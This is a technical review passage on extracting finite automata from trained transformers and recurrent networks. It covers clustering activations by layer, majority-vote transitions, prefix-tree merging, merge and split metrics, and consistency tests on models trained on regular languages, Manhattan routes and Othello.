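In a causally masked transformer, the obvious position to take activations from is the last one in the prefix, or the separator after it if the strings contain separators.

An encoder is a transformer without a causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole string. Its vector at the second position of 0100 doesn't represent the prefix 01, because it may also depend on the two zeros that follow. Encoders often have a special summary token from which the network computes its answer. To get one vector per prefix, as in the extraction by Zhang, Wei and Sun, the experimenter has to run each prefix separately as a complete string. For a string of length 32, this takes 33 runs covering 561 positions,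 compared with 33 positions in a single causal run.

The summary token is useful because it starts out the same for every prefix and the network is trained to collect the relevant information there. But at the last layer it may contain only the answer, like the final position of a causal network. The training strings must also include short ones, or the short prefixes will be unfamiliar inputs.

Li and Cotterell's recogniser uses a causal mask and appends an end symbol as a summary token, where it computes a single accept or reject label. The earlier positions have no label, so their activations may contain only partial information that is combined at the end position. For a network trained this way, the experimenter should place an end symbol directly after each prefix and read the vector there. This takes less computation than in an encoder, because the earlier positions cannot attend to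 the end symbol and their activations can be reused.

### Running the same clustering at every layer

No layer is reliably best, so the experimenter should try them all. Wu and Varshney (2024) did this in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, although their clusters represent tasks instead of automaton states. They trained a six-layer transformer on artificial instructions, ran k-means (an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres) at every layer, and compared the clusters with the true tasks. Agreement generally improved towards the higher layers. The score for the input embedding, their baseline, barely changed during training. Their network had to identify the task to give the right output, so training encouraged it to represent the task near the top. Training on membership labels does not similarly encourage a network to represent q0, q1 and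 q2 there.

For automaton states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the vectors for one fixed set of prefixes at the input embedding, after every attention and feed-forward step, and after the final normalisation. Add the joined vector, with each layer scaled to the same average size.
2. Cluster each set of vectors with the same algorithm, the same settings and the same random seeds. If the settings are tuned separately for each layer, differences between layers may come from the tuning.
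3. Assign held-out prefixes to the existing clusters and calculate merge and split scores against the target states. Count how often pairs of prefixes in the same cluster move to different clusters on the same next symbol.
4. Break the scores down by prefix length, because deeper layers may be needed for longer prefixes.
5. Repeat the whole sweep on several trained networks and on an untrained network of the same shape.

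The input embedding is a strong baseline. For the 15 prefixes of length three or less in the running example, it distinguishes only the empty prefix, prefixes that end in 0 and prefixes that end in 1. Labelling each group with its most common state is right for 12 of the 15 prefixes, or 80%, so a score of 85% at layer 2 would be a small improvement. Sampling the four states equally often makes this baseline much weaker.

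The report should show the scores for every layer and every network, including those where the clustering failed. If the rest of the extraction needs a single layer, the experimenter should choose it on one set of held-out prefixes and measure its performance on another. A 12-layer network offers more than two dozen candidate vectors when attention and feed-forward steps count separately, and the best of that many scores will tend to overstate how well the chosen vector performs.

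## Grouping the vectors and reading off the transitions

After choosing a layer and a position, the experimenter has one vector for each prefix. The next steps are to cluster these vectors and count the transitions between clusters. Most of the details come from work on recurrent networks. The calculations use only vectors, labels and pairs of prefixes, so they also work on a transformer, but the reported success rates may not carry over.

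### K-means

K-means divides the vectors into k clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$. The centre $\mu_c$ of each cluster is the average of its vectors, and the algorithm tries to make the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \sum_{h \in C_c} \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The algorithm starts from k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase J, but the process can stop at a poor solution, so the usual practice is to run it from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of J that multiplies each cluster's inner sum by the number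 of vectors in it. That would penalise large clusters more heavily, but standard software minimises J as defined above.

The objective favours common states over rare ones. Suppose two groups of n and m vectors have centres a distance D apart. Putting them in one cluster adds

$$\frac{nm}{n+m} D^2$$

to J. Among the 15 short prefixes of the running example, merging q0 and q1 (8 and 4 prefixes) adds 2.67D², while merging q2 and q3 (2 and 1) adds only 0.67D². With k = 4, the algorithm may therefore merge q2 with q3 and use the spare cluster to cut q0 in two, if the q0 vectors are spread out enough. Balanced sampling removes this bias. With 100 prefixes per state, every merge of two states adds 50D².

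### Scaling and the measure of distance

A dimension whose values run from −50 to 50 will affect the clustering far more than one whose values run from −1 to 1. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) therefore standardises the activations of its recurrent networks before clustering, which gives every dimension the same spread. But a dimension containing only slight noise then counts as much as one that separates the states, so it is worth clustering both the raw and the standardised activations.

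Marzouk left recurrent networks with ReLU activations out of his experiments because their values have no upper limit and clustering is sensitive to that. A transformer's residual stream also has no fixed limits before the final normalisation, so the problem is likely to appear at the middle layers.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

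Cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs of vectors the same way after the final normalisation, but they can rank them differently at other layers. If a layer represented one final zero by some vector v and two final zeros by 2v, Euclidean distance could distinguish q1 from q2, but cosine similarity could not.

Cosine similarity is also sensitive to any component that all the vectors share. For example, (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.995, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The experimenter should therefore subtract the average over all prefixes before using cosine. A transformer's own normalisation doesn't do this, because it normalises each vector separately.

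### Hierarchical and density-based clustering

Agglomerative clustering, the usual hierarchical method, starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. This produces a tree, which the experimenter can cut at any number of clusters without running the algorithm again. The method requires a lot of computation on large samples because it normally compares all pairs of vectors. A thousand strings of length 32 have 33,000 prefixes, counting duplicates, and therefore about 544 million pairs.

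Density-based methods such as DBSCAN find regions where many vectors lie within a fixed radius of each other. They don't require k in advance and can find clusters of irregular shape. But they label isolated vectors as noise, and an automaton needs a state for every prefix. In the 15-prefix sample, q3 has only one vector, which would probably be labeled noise. OPTICS, a related method, handles clusters of different densities better.

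Ginn and colleagues tried DBSCAN and OPTICS and found no clear benefit over k-means. Marzouk lists hierarchical clustering and self-organising maps among the methods researchers have used, but says k-means remains the most popular because it is simple. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison on a transformer trained on a regular language.

### The majority vote

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis describe a simple version of the whole procedure, based on work by Wang and colleagues, and use it as a baseline.

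1. Collect the hidden vector and the accept or reject label of every prefix of every sampled string.
2. Run k-means with k = 20. Each cluster becomes a state.
3. Make the cluster that contains the vector for the start symbol the start state.
4. Make a cluster accepting if most of its prefixes have the label "accept".
5. For each cluster and symbol, look at where the prefixes in that cluster go when that symbol follows. The most common destination becomes the next state.

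All five steps work on a causally masked transformer. The start symbol has the same vector in every string, and neighbouring positions in one run give the vectors before and after a move. The experimenter should count each distinct move once. Across the eight binary strings of length three, the move from ε to 0 occurs four times, but the two vectors are the same each time, so the repeats add no evidence.

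Suppose the clusters for the running example match the target states exactly. Extending each of the seven prefixes of length two or less by each of the two symbols gives 14 moves.

| Cluster | Prefixes | Votes on 0 | Votes on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | ε, 1, 01, 11 | 4 for q1 | 4 for q0 |
| q1 | 0, 10 | 2 for q2 | 2 for q0 |
| q2 | 00 | 1 for q3 | 1 for q0 |
| q3 | none | none | none |

Every vote is unanimous, and all six transitions are correct. The only gap is q3, because the sample shows nothing about what follows 000.

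Merrill and Tsilivis define a DFA so that every missing transition leads to an extra rejecting state with no way out. This happens to give the right answers here because q3 is a garbage state. It would fail on a smaller sample. If the strings stopped at length two, q2 would have no votes, and the automaton would reject 001, which is in the language. It is safer to run the network on the missing cases. Here the prefixes 0000 and 0001 fill both gaps.

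Ginn and colleagues generate extra strings for this purpose. They extract finite-state transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read, for tasks such as inflecting words. For inflection, they combine known words with grammatical tags that those words did not have in the training data. Leaving out the extra strings lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points on three of four datasets and raised it slightly on the fourth.

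Transition consistency is the share of observed moves that agree with the majority. If N(c, σ, c′) is the number of distinct prefixes in cluster c that move to cluster c′ on the symbol σ, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_{c,\sigma} \max_{c'} N(c, \sigma, c')}{\sum_{c,\sigma,c'} N(c, \sigma, c')}$$

In the example, consistency is 14/14, or 100%. The formula ignores transitions without votes, so the experimenter should also report how many transitions have votes, in this case six of eight. A single cluster containing every vector would also score 100%, so consistency is informative only alongside other measures.

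The number of votes also matters. If the prefixes were independent random draws, the 95% upper limit on the share of such prefixes that go somewhere else would be 53% after four unanimous votes and about 5% after sixty.

### Choosing the number of clusters

An experimenter who knows the target automaton can set k to its number of states. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, did this with two-layer transformers of width 64, trained on strings of length 40 from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. He ran k-means with k = 4 on the residual stream after the second layer and named the clusters by finding the one-to-one match with the hidden states that fitted best. The next hidden state is random, so he estimated a table of probabilities instead of one next state per symbol. Each entry is the share of moves out of cluster i that end in cluster j:

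$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{\text{moves from } i \text{ to } j}{\text{all moves from } i}$$

He never counted a move from the end of one string to the start of the next. He also added a small constant to the counts, which avoids zero probabilities but would make a cluster with no observed moves appear to lead to every cluster with equal probability.

The table below gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated transition probabilities, which is zero when they match exactly. "Shuffled" means that the cluster labels were shuffled before counting.

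| How clearly symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Knowing the right k was therefore not enough to recover the transitions when the symbols gave little information about the hidden state. An untrained network did almost as well as a trained one when the symbols were highly informative.

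Even for a DFA, the number of clusters, k, may need to differ from the correct number of states, because the network may represent one state by several separate groups of vectors. In most applications, the correct number of states is also unknown. Dong and colleagues start with k = 2 and increase it by one at a time until the extracted automaton reaches a preset fidelity or time runs out. This tends to give a small automaton, though not always the smallest, because a larger k sometimes led to fewer states in their experiments.

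The more common approach is to use more clusters than needed and merge the extra ones afterwards. Marzouk describes this as the general rule for k-means. Merrill and Tsilivis found that their results were not very sensitive to the number of clusters, and Ginn and colleagues used at least 50, tuning the exact number on held-out data.

Minimisation merges the surplus clusters. It first splits the states into accepting and rejecting ones, then keeps splitting any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol. Suppose k-means puts the empty prefix in its own cluster, E, because the vector at the start symbol differs from all the others, and puts the rest of q0 in another cluster, R. Suppose also that the extra prefixes have filled in q3's transitions.

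1. The first division is {E, R, q1, q2} and {q3}.
2. On 0, q2 goes to the rejecting group and the others do not, so q2 gets its own group.
3. On 0, q1 now goes to the group of q2, while E and R go to q1, so q1 gets its own group.
4. E and R both go to q1 on 0 and to R on 1. Nothing distinguishes them, so they become one state.

Minimising the extracted machine gives the four-state target automaton. This shows that the machine behaves correctly, but not that the vectors formed four groups, because every correct DFA for this language minimises to the same four states. The experimenter should therefore report both the number of clusters before minimisation and the number of states after it.

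Using more clusters also leaves fewer votes for each transition. With 20 clusters and two symbols there are 40 transitions to determine, so the 14 moves above would leave at least 26 of them without a vote. Errors in transitions decided by few votes can prevent minimisation from combining clusters, since it combines only states that agree on every continuation. This may be one reason the machines Ginn and colleagues extracted are so large. Their transducer for inflecting words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 280 states even after minimisation. A transducer that experts wrote by hand has 30 states and the same test accuracy, 86.5%.

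### Merging a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis propose an alternative that needs neither k nor a vote. They first build a prefix tree, in which every prefix in the sample is a separate state with the label the network gives it. This tree is correct on the sampled strings but does not classify longer ones. They then merge two states if the states have the same label and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is a tolerance, normally 0.01. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.

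In the running example, the tree for strings up to length three has 15 states. If 1 is close enough to ε, merging the two turns the branch from ε to 1 into a loop, so the automaton can read any number of 1s. If the close pairs are exactly the equivalent pairs, the tree shrinks to the four target states with the same six transitions as before. The labels help little here because they only separate 000 from the other strings.

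Merging can leave a state with two next states for the same symbol. The method keeps both, which makes the machine nondeterministic, and a standard construction turns it into an equivalent DFA. Minimisation then removes the redundant states.

To test the method, they trained simple recurrent networks with 100-dimensional hidden vectors on the seven Tomita languages. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training. For the main comparison, they built each prefix tree from 300 strings of length ten and tested the extracted automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, with five random samples per language.

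| Language | Prefix-tree merging | K-means baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 7 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

Both methods recovered the running example, Tomita 4. Merrill and Tsilivis count three states in it because their definition leaves the garbage state implicit. On Tomita 7, which contains the strings of the form 0\*1\*0\*1\*, merging found exactly the right automaton in three of five runs. The baseline performed at about chance, and its smallest automaton had only one state. Merrill and Tsilivis do not explain the baseline's poor result. The clusters may have mixed several target states, and the majority vote may then have removed the rarer moves between them.

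For the language (ab)\*, a tolerance of κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A tolerance of 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two. A tolerance that is too small is therefore safer than one that is too large, as long as the sample is large enough.

The choice of 0.01 has a theoretical justification for these networks. Their activation function, tanh, has limits of −1 and 1, and long training tends to push the values towards those limits. Two 100-dimensional vectors of ones and minus ones that differ in one place have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 merges two such vectors only if they are identical. Training past perfect accuracy also made extraction easier. For Tomita 6, extraction needed far fewer strings with a network trained for 20 epochs than with one trained for two,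 although both had 100% accuracy. A transformer's residual stream has no such limits, so neither the threshold nor its justification carries over directly.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar method on recurrent networks trained on parity. It treats two input sequences as the same state when their hidden vectors coincide, since the network cannot distinguish them from then on. This reasoning does not apply to a transformer's top layer.

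### When a vote is divided

A vote is divided when prefixes in the same cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol. Suppose k-means puts q0 and q1 into one cluster, A, and separates q2 and q3 correctly. In the sample of 14 moves, A has six votes on the symbol 0. The four prefixes from q0 stay in A, and the two from q1 move to q2. By majority, A transitions to itself on 0, so the automaton never leaves A and accepts every string. Consistency is still 12/14, or 86%.

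Some methods avoid the conflict because they don't check for it. Omlin and Giles's outward exploration, for example, records each transition using only the first vector to reach a cell. Marzouk notes that conflicts arise only when the experimenter samples strings at random. But exploration doesn't remove the underlying mixture, and its result depends on which prefix came first.

Ginn and colleagues split the cluster instead. Beginning at the start state, they check whether any symbol leads to two or more destinations whose vote counts pass a threshold. If so, they train a classifier, either a support vector machine or logistic regression, to separate the vectors by destination, and each side becomes a new state. Splitting a state can create new conflicts in the states that lead into it, so the algorithm rechecks those. It deletes destinations below the threshold, then finally removes unreachable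 states and minimises the machine.

In the example, A contains 12 of the 15 vectors. For six of them, the sample shows what follows the prefix, and these six train the classifier. The vectors for ε, 1, 01 and 11 are on one side, and those for 0 and 10 are on the other. The classifier then places the six prefixes of length three. If it puts 010 and 110 with 0 and 10, and the other four with ε, the split recovers q0 and q1.

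The threshold removes rare moves on the assumption that they are mistakes. With a threshold above two votes, the algorithm would delete the two moves to q2 in this example, which are correct. A successful split is also weak evidence when there are few vectors. In 16 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 17 points into any two groups unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. The experimenter should therefore check the boundary on held-out prefixes. Ginn and colleagues report that their full method beat two classical algorithms on nearly every dataset, but they do not report results without the splitting step, so its contribution is unknown.

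A third option is to keep all the destinations as probabilities. Dong and colleagues replace each string with the sequence of clusters the network visits, then build a probabilistic automaton from these sequences. One cluster can become several states if what follows it depends on what came before it. They compared this method with one that keeps only the most frequent transitions, on two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. Their method's average fidelity was 94% on the Tomita languages and 96% on IMDB film reviews, compared with 64% and 62% for the other method. However, the network has to process each string first to produce the clusters the automaton reads, so these figures do not show how well the automaton would predict the network from the string alone.

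Before choosing a remedy, the experimenter can check whether the current cluster leaves out something about the past. X scored how well different amounts of history predict the next cluster, with lower scores being better. When the symbols clearly revealed the hidden state, the score was 1.371 with no history, 1.266 with the current cluster, and 1.256 with both the current and previous clusters. The small improvement from adding the previous cluster suggests that the current one contained most of the useful information. For a DFA, every prediction should also include the next symbol. If the previous cluster still helps, the current one probably mixes states, and splitting it makes more sense than discarding the minority.

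### Discrete codes imposed in training

Clustering after training approximates continuous vectors by a few centres. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) instead fine-tunes a transformer so that parts of it can produce only a limited set of vectors, called codes. During each run, the network compares an activation with every code by cosine similarity and replaces it with the most similar code, or with the sum of the several most similar. Training adjusts both the codes and the rest of the network. The codes replace the outputs of attention heads or feed-forward steps before these enter the residual stream. The residual stream is therefore a sum of many codes, and no single code has to represent the whole state.

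The finite-state-machine experiment uses 100 states, each with ten randomly chosen successors. Every state is a two-digit number, and the four-layer network reads and predicts one digit at a time. The main measure is how often the network's output moves from one state to a permitted next state. Choosing states at random would succeed 10% of the time.

| Network | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| No codes | 96.77% |
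| Codes on attention, whole network fine-tuned | 96.39% |
| Codes on attention, network frozen, codes trained only to match its activations | 43.44% |
| One code per attention head and feed-forward step, fine-tuned | 63.65% |
| 128 codes per attention head and feed-forward step, fine-tuned | 95.82% |

The frozen network is the closest to ordinary clustering, since its codes only approximate existing activations. Its poor result suggests that the network can depend on the differences between a vector and its cluster centre. The comparison is harsh, though, because the codes replace the activations of every attention head in every layer, while automaton extraction usually clusters one layer and does not change the network's computation.

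Tamkin and colleagues analysed the network that made permitted moves 63.65% of the time and used one code at each step. Some codes in its last three feed-forward layers activated on particular states, and detected those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Changing a single feed-forward layer had much less effect, so the information was spread over several layers.

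These codes are easier to interpret than clusters, but they describe the fine-tuned network, which performs noticeably worse than the original. The task also requires little memory because the last two digits determine the current state, whereas in the running example the state can depend on a "000" much earlier in the string. Tamkin and colleagues matched the codes to states they already knew and did not construct an automaton from the codes.

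Some codes also responded to several states at once. This was more common in layers closer to the output, and the states that shared a code tended to have similar next-digit predictions. Discrete codes in a late layer could therefore merge q0 and q1, which allow the same next symbols, just as k-means does.

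## Measuring merged and split states

K-means returns k clusters whether or not they match any states, so the experimenter has to check them against the target automaton, which gives the correct state of every prefix. The simplest check is to compare pairs of prefixes. The merge rate is the fraction of pairs from different target states that fall in the same cluster. The split rate is the fraction of pairs from the same target state that fall in different clusters. Both rates can be computed without assigning each cluster to a state, so they still work when there are more clusters than states.

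A large sample has too many pairs to check one by one, but a table of counts is enough. Let $n$ be the number of prefixes, $n_q$ the number in state q, $n_c$ the number in cluster c, and $n_{qc}$ the number in both. Then

$$\text{merge rate} = \frac{\sum_c \binom{n_c}{2} - \sum_{q,c} \binom{n_{qc}}{2}}{\binom{n}{2} - \sum_q \binom{n_q}{2}}, \qquad \text{split rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{q,c} \binom{n_{qc}}{2}}{\sum_q \binom{n_q}{2}}$$

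where $\binom{n}{2} = n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among n prefixes.

### Both errors on the 15 prefixes

The 15 prefixes of length three or less in the running example form 105 pairs. Both prefixes belong to the same state in 35 pairs (28 in q0, six in q1 and one in q2) and to different states in the other 70.

Suppose k-means puts q0 and q1 into one cluster. The eight q0 prefixes and four q1 prefixes form 32 wrongly merged pairs, so the merge rate is 32/70, or 46%. The split rate is zero. The majority vote for the cluster's transition on 0 is four to two for staying in the cluster, so the automaton again accepts every string. It is right on 14 of the 15 prefixes, but would be right on only 7.8% of random strings of length 32.

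Merging q2 with q3 instead joins only two of the 70 pairs, a merge rate of 3%. Two of the three prefixes in the merged cluster have the label "accept", so the cluster becomes an accepting state. This leaves no rejecting state, so the automaton again accepts every string. A low merge rate therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct automaton.

If the clusters are correct except that k-means splits q0 by length, the prefixes ε, 01 and 11 form an even-length cluster, and 1, 001, 011, 101 and 111 form an odd-length one. This separates 3 × 5 = 15 of the 35 same-state pairs, so the split rate is 43%, while the merge rate is zero. Both halves of q0 accept, both lead to q1 on 0, and each leads to the other on 1. No continuation distinguishes them, so minimisation combines them.

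The split does affect the votes in q1, however, even though q1 itself contains no error. On the symbol 1, the q1 prefix 0 becomes 01, which is in the even cluster, and the q1 prefix 10 becomes 101, which is in the odd cluster, so the vote is tied. If single votes passed its threshold, Ginn and colleagues' splitting method would needlessly split q1 by length as well.

A divided vote can thus come from a merge in the current cluster or a split in the next one. To find out which, the experimenter can resolve the conflict each way and minimise both resulting automata. Here they reduce to the same machine, so the competing destinations are parts of one state. When q0 and q1 share a cluster, the two resolutions give different machines, one that accepts every string and one that rejects some.

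### Homogeneity and completeness

Clustering software often reports homogeneity and completeness, which use entropy, instead of pair counts. H(S) is the average number of bits needed to specify the target state of a randomly chosen prefix, and H(S | C) is the average number still needed once the prefix's cluster is known. H(C) and H(C | S) are the same quantities with clusters and states swapped.

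$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(S \mid C)}{H(S)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid S)}{H(C)}$$

Merging different states into one cluster lowers homogeneity, because a prefix's cluster no longer determines its state. Completeness falls when one state is split across several clusters, since knowing the state is then not enough to identify the cluster. The table gives all four measures for several ways of clustering the 15 prefixes.

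| Clustering | Merge rate | Split rate | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four target states | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| q0 and q1 merged | 46% | 0% | 0.55 | 1 |
| q2 and q3 merged | 3% | 0% | 0.89 | 1 |
| q0 split by even and odd length | 0% | 43% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Grouped by last symbol only | 20% | 20% | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| One cluster for everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A separate cluster for every prefix | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.42 |

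The experimenter has to report both merging and splitting errors because, as the two extreme clusterings show, a bad choice of k can reduce either one to zero. Completeness is also a lenient measure of splitting, since it is still 0.42 when every prefix has its own cluster.

The input-embedding baseline, which groups prefixes by their last symbol, has a homogeneity of 0.61, higher than the score for a clustering that recovers q2 and q3 perfectly but merges q0 with q1.

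All these measures depend on how many prefixes the sample contains from each state. With 100 prefixes from each of four states, merging any two states would give a merge rate of 10,000/60,000, or 17%, and cutting any one state in half would give a split rate of 13%. Balanced samples therefore make the rates easier to compare, but the experimenter still needs the full table of counts by state and cluster to see which states were merged or split.

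Either the clustering or the network can cause a high merge rate, and training a classifier on the true states can help tell which. If the classifier separates two states on held-out prefixes but k-means merges them, the vectors contain the distinction and the clustering missed it. If even a nonlinear classifier fails, as with one of Li and Cotterell's language models, the states probably overlap in the vectors, and a different clustering algorithm is unlikely to help.

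### How tightly trained networks group equivalent prefixes

No published study seems to report merge or split rates for plain clustering of activations from a transformer trained on a regular language. The closest evidence is Adriaensen and Maene's alignment test on one-layer state-prediction networks trained on strings of length 32. The test compared the directions of final-layer vectors and did not use k-means. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each state's vectors and their mean.

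| Language | States other than the garbage state | Garbage state |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of ones only | 0.960 | 0.990 |
| Strings that start with 1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Gridworld with two squares | over 0.999, over 0.999 | none |
| Gridworld with three squares | 0.980, 0.977, 0.960 | none |
| (01)\* | 0.774, 0.845 | 0.992 |
| (0(01)\*1)\* | 0.905, 0.890, 0.911 | 0.991 |

The second row leaves out the start state because the automaton never returns to it. A cosine of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of under 3 degrees, 0.960 to 16 degrees and 0.774 to 39 degrees. For strings of ones, the similarity also stayed about constant up to length 100. These results give little reason to expect k-means to split the states of the first four languages.

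Tight groups can still merge if they lie close together. For strings that start with 1, the average directions of the start, accepting and garbage states are nearly the same. Most of each vector is a component shared by all three states, and this component doesn't affect which label gets the highest probability. The states differ only in the small remaining component.

Whether k-means can separate such groups depends on the distance between their centres relative to their spread. Unit vectors with a cosine of 0.999 to their average direction lie about 0.045 from it. Two states whose average directions have a cosine of 0.98 are 0.20 apart, more than four times that spread, so k-means should separate them. At a cosine of 0.999, the centres would be only 0.045 apart, the same as the spread, and the groups would overlap. A fixed similarity threshold is riskier. If the average directions of the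 start and garbage states had a cosine above 0.99, prefix-tree merging with its usual tolerance would combine the two states under membership labels, since both reject.

The figures for (01)\* reflect a different problem. The vectors for its two non-garbage states pointed in the right directions up to about length 10 and in the garbage state's direction after that. Each state is therefore split by length, and its longer prefixes merge with the garbage state. Only one string of each length avoids the garbage state, the one that alternates 0 and 1, starting with 0. If the change came exactly after length 10, 22 of the 33 non-garbage prefixes up to length 32 would land in the garbage cluster. Random test strings almost never contain these prefixes. The three networks trained on this language had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.000 on random strings of length 100.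 Always predicting the most common state would have scored 0.970.

For the languages of strings whose length is divisible by two or by three, the vectors lined up only at the training lengths. Clustering prefixes of up to 32 symbols could therefore give a merge rate near zero, even though the same network mixes the states at slightly longer lengths. Its F1 score at length 100 was 0.638 for divisibility by two and 0.537 for divisibility by three. A single merge rate over all lengths would obscure this change.

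For parity, vectors for the same state never shared a direction, even though the networks averaged an F1 score of 0.982 at length 10. On long strings, the vectors were almost perpendicular to the line that separates the two output labels. With k = 2, k-means would probably divide the vectors by something unrelated to the state, such as length. In a balanced sample, that would produce merge and split rates of about 50% each, the same as random assignment.

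### Merges that appear only on long prefixes

Adriaensen and Maene also looked for strings on which their best networks fail. A zero followed by many ones belongs to the garbage state in both the language of all-ones strings and the language of strings that start with 1. The network trained on the first language mislabeled this prefix as all ones from position 54. The network trained on the second made the corresponding mistake from position 132.

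They explain both failures by saturation of the attention mechanism. Every additional 1 takes some softmax weight away from the only symbol that matters. Suppose the network gives a zero 50 times as much weight as a one. In a string of length T with a single zero, the weight on the zero is

$$\frac{50}{50 + (T - 1)}$$

which is 85% at length 10, 49% at length 54 and 5% at length 1,000. The scores that determine the weights have an upper limit in a trained network, so the influence of one symbol must eventually shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T. A one-layer network therefore has to give almost the same vector to 0111…1 and 1111…1 once the strings are long enough, even though they belong to different states.

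A random sample would rarely reveal this merge. The networks trained on strings of ones had an F1 score of 1.000 on random strings of length 1,000, because a random string with an early zero nearly always contains many more zeros, and each one helps the network recognise the garbage state. The experimenter should therefore add pairs of long prefixes that differ in one early symbol but belong to different states. In the running example, 000 and 100, each followed by n ones, form such a pair because they lead to q3 and q0 respectively. Clustering these pairs for increasing n would show the length at which the two states begin to merge.

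A reset string makes the state easier to recognise because it leads the automaton to the same state from every starting state. In the three-square gridworld, 00 always leads to one end of the line and 11 to the other, so the latest such pair and the moves after it are enough to determine the state. On the string 010101…, which contains neither pair, the network mislabelled one of the states before position 40.

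The same explanation fits the languages (01)\* and (0(01)\*1)\*. Their reset strings all lead to the garbage state, so a prefix outside the garbage state cannot contain one. The network trained on (0(01)\*1)\* began mislabeling the alternating string at position 13, well within the training length. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that training data dominated by the garbage state at later positions may have contributed to this early failure.

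In the running example, every reset string also leads to the garbage state, q3, because no string leads out of it. But the most recent symbols are enough to distinguish q0, q1 and q2. The reset-string explanation therefore suggests that merges on long prefixes would mostly involve q3, though nobody has tested this.

### States that behave differently

A split is harmless only if the separated prefixes have the same continuations. Adriaensen and Maene found a split that seems to fail this condition in one of three networks trained with next-symbol labels on accepted strings of (0(01)\*1)\*. The machines extracted from two of the networks had three states, one fewer than the target, while in the machine from the third network the last state appeared twice. They extracted the machines with L\*, a query-based algorithm that creates a new state only when some continuation gets a different answer.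 The two copies must therefore behave differently, so minimisation could not combine them. If clustering separated the same prefixes, the split would reflect a real inconsistency in the network.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, measure this kind of inconsistency from a model's output alone. Their tests apply to automata that, like the running example, accept in every state except one garbage state. A transformer gives every possible next symbol a nonzero probability, so they count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above a threshold, normally 1%.

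Their compression test detects splitting. It takes two prefixes of the same state, samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one of them, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of the 30. Their distinction test detects merging. It takes prefixes of different states and uses the boundary between the states. The boundary contains the continuations that one state allows and the other does not, except those in which an earlier part already distinguishes the states.

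In the running example, the boundary from q0 to q1 contains only 00, which is allowed after q0 but not after q1. The boundary from q0 to q2 contains only 0. If $B(q_1, q_2)$ is the true boundary and $L_m(s)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after prefix s, then

$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{\left| B(q_1, q_2) \cap \left( L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2) \right) \right|}{\left| B(q_1, q_2) \right|}$$

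Distinction precision measures how much of the model's own boundary is correct. The automaton that accepts every string is right on 14 of the 15 short prefixes, but its recall on q0 and q1 is zero because it accepts 00 after both. It passes every compression test because it treats all prefixes alike.

The main experiment used taxi directions in Manhattan. Each string begins with an origin and a destination and continues with compass directions such as "north". A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on shortest paths, shortest paths with random traffic delays, and random walks. The shortest-path model had 12 layers and the other two had 48. The researchers also tested two existing Othello transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games.

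| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello championship games | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Synthetic Othello games | 98% | 99% | 100% |

In its behaviour, the random-walk model rarely merges states but often splits them, while the two shortest-path models do both. Yet for all three map models, the most probable next direction was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection from the last layer in 91% to 99% of cases. This is easier than recovering the full state, which also includes the destination. Even so, a model can behave inconsistently when its vectors contain most of the state.

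The errors affected the Othello models' play. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the models' moves with random legal ones, the model trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of its games legally, while the model trained on championship games completed 5%.

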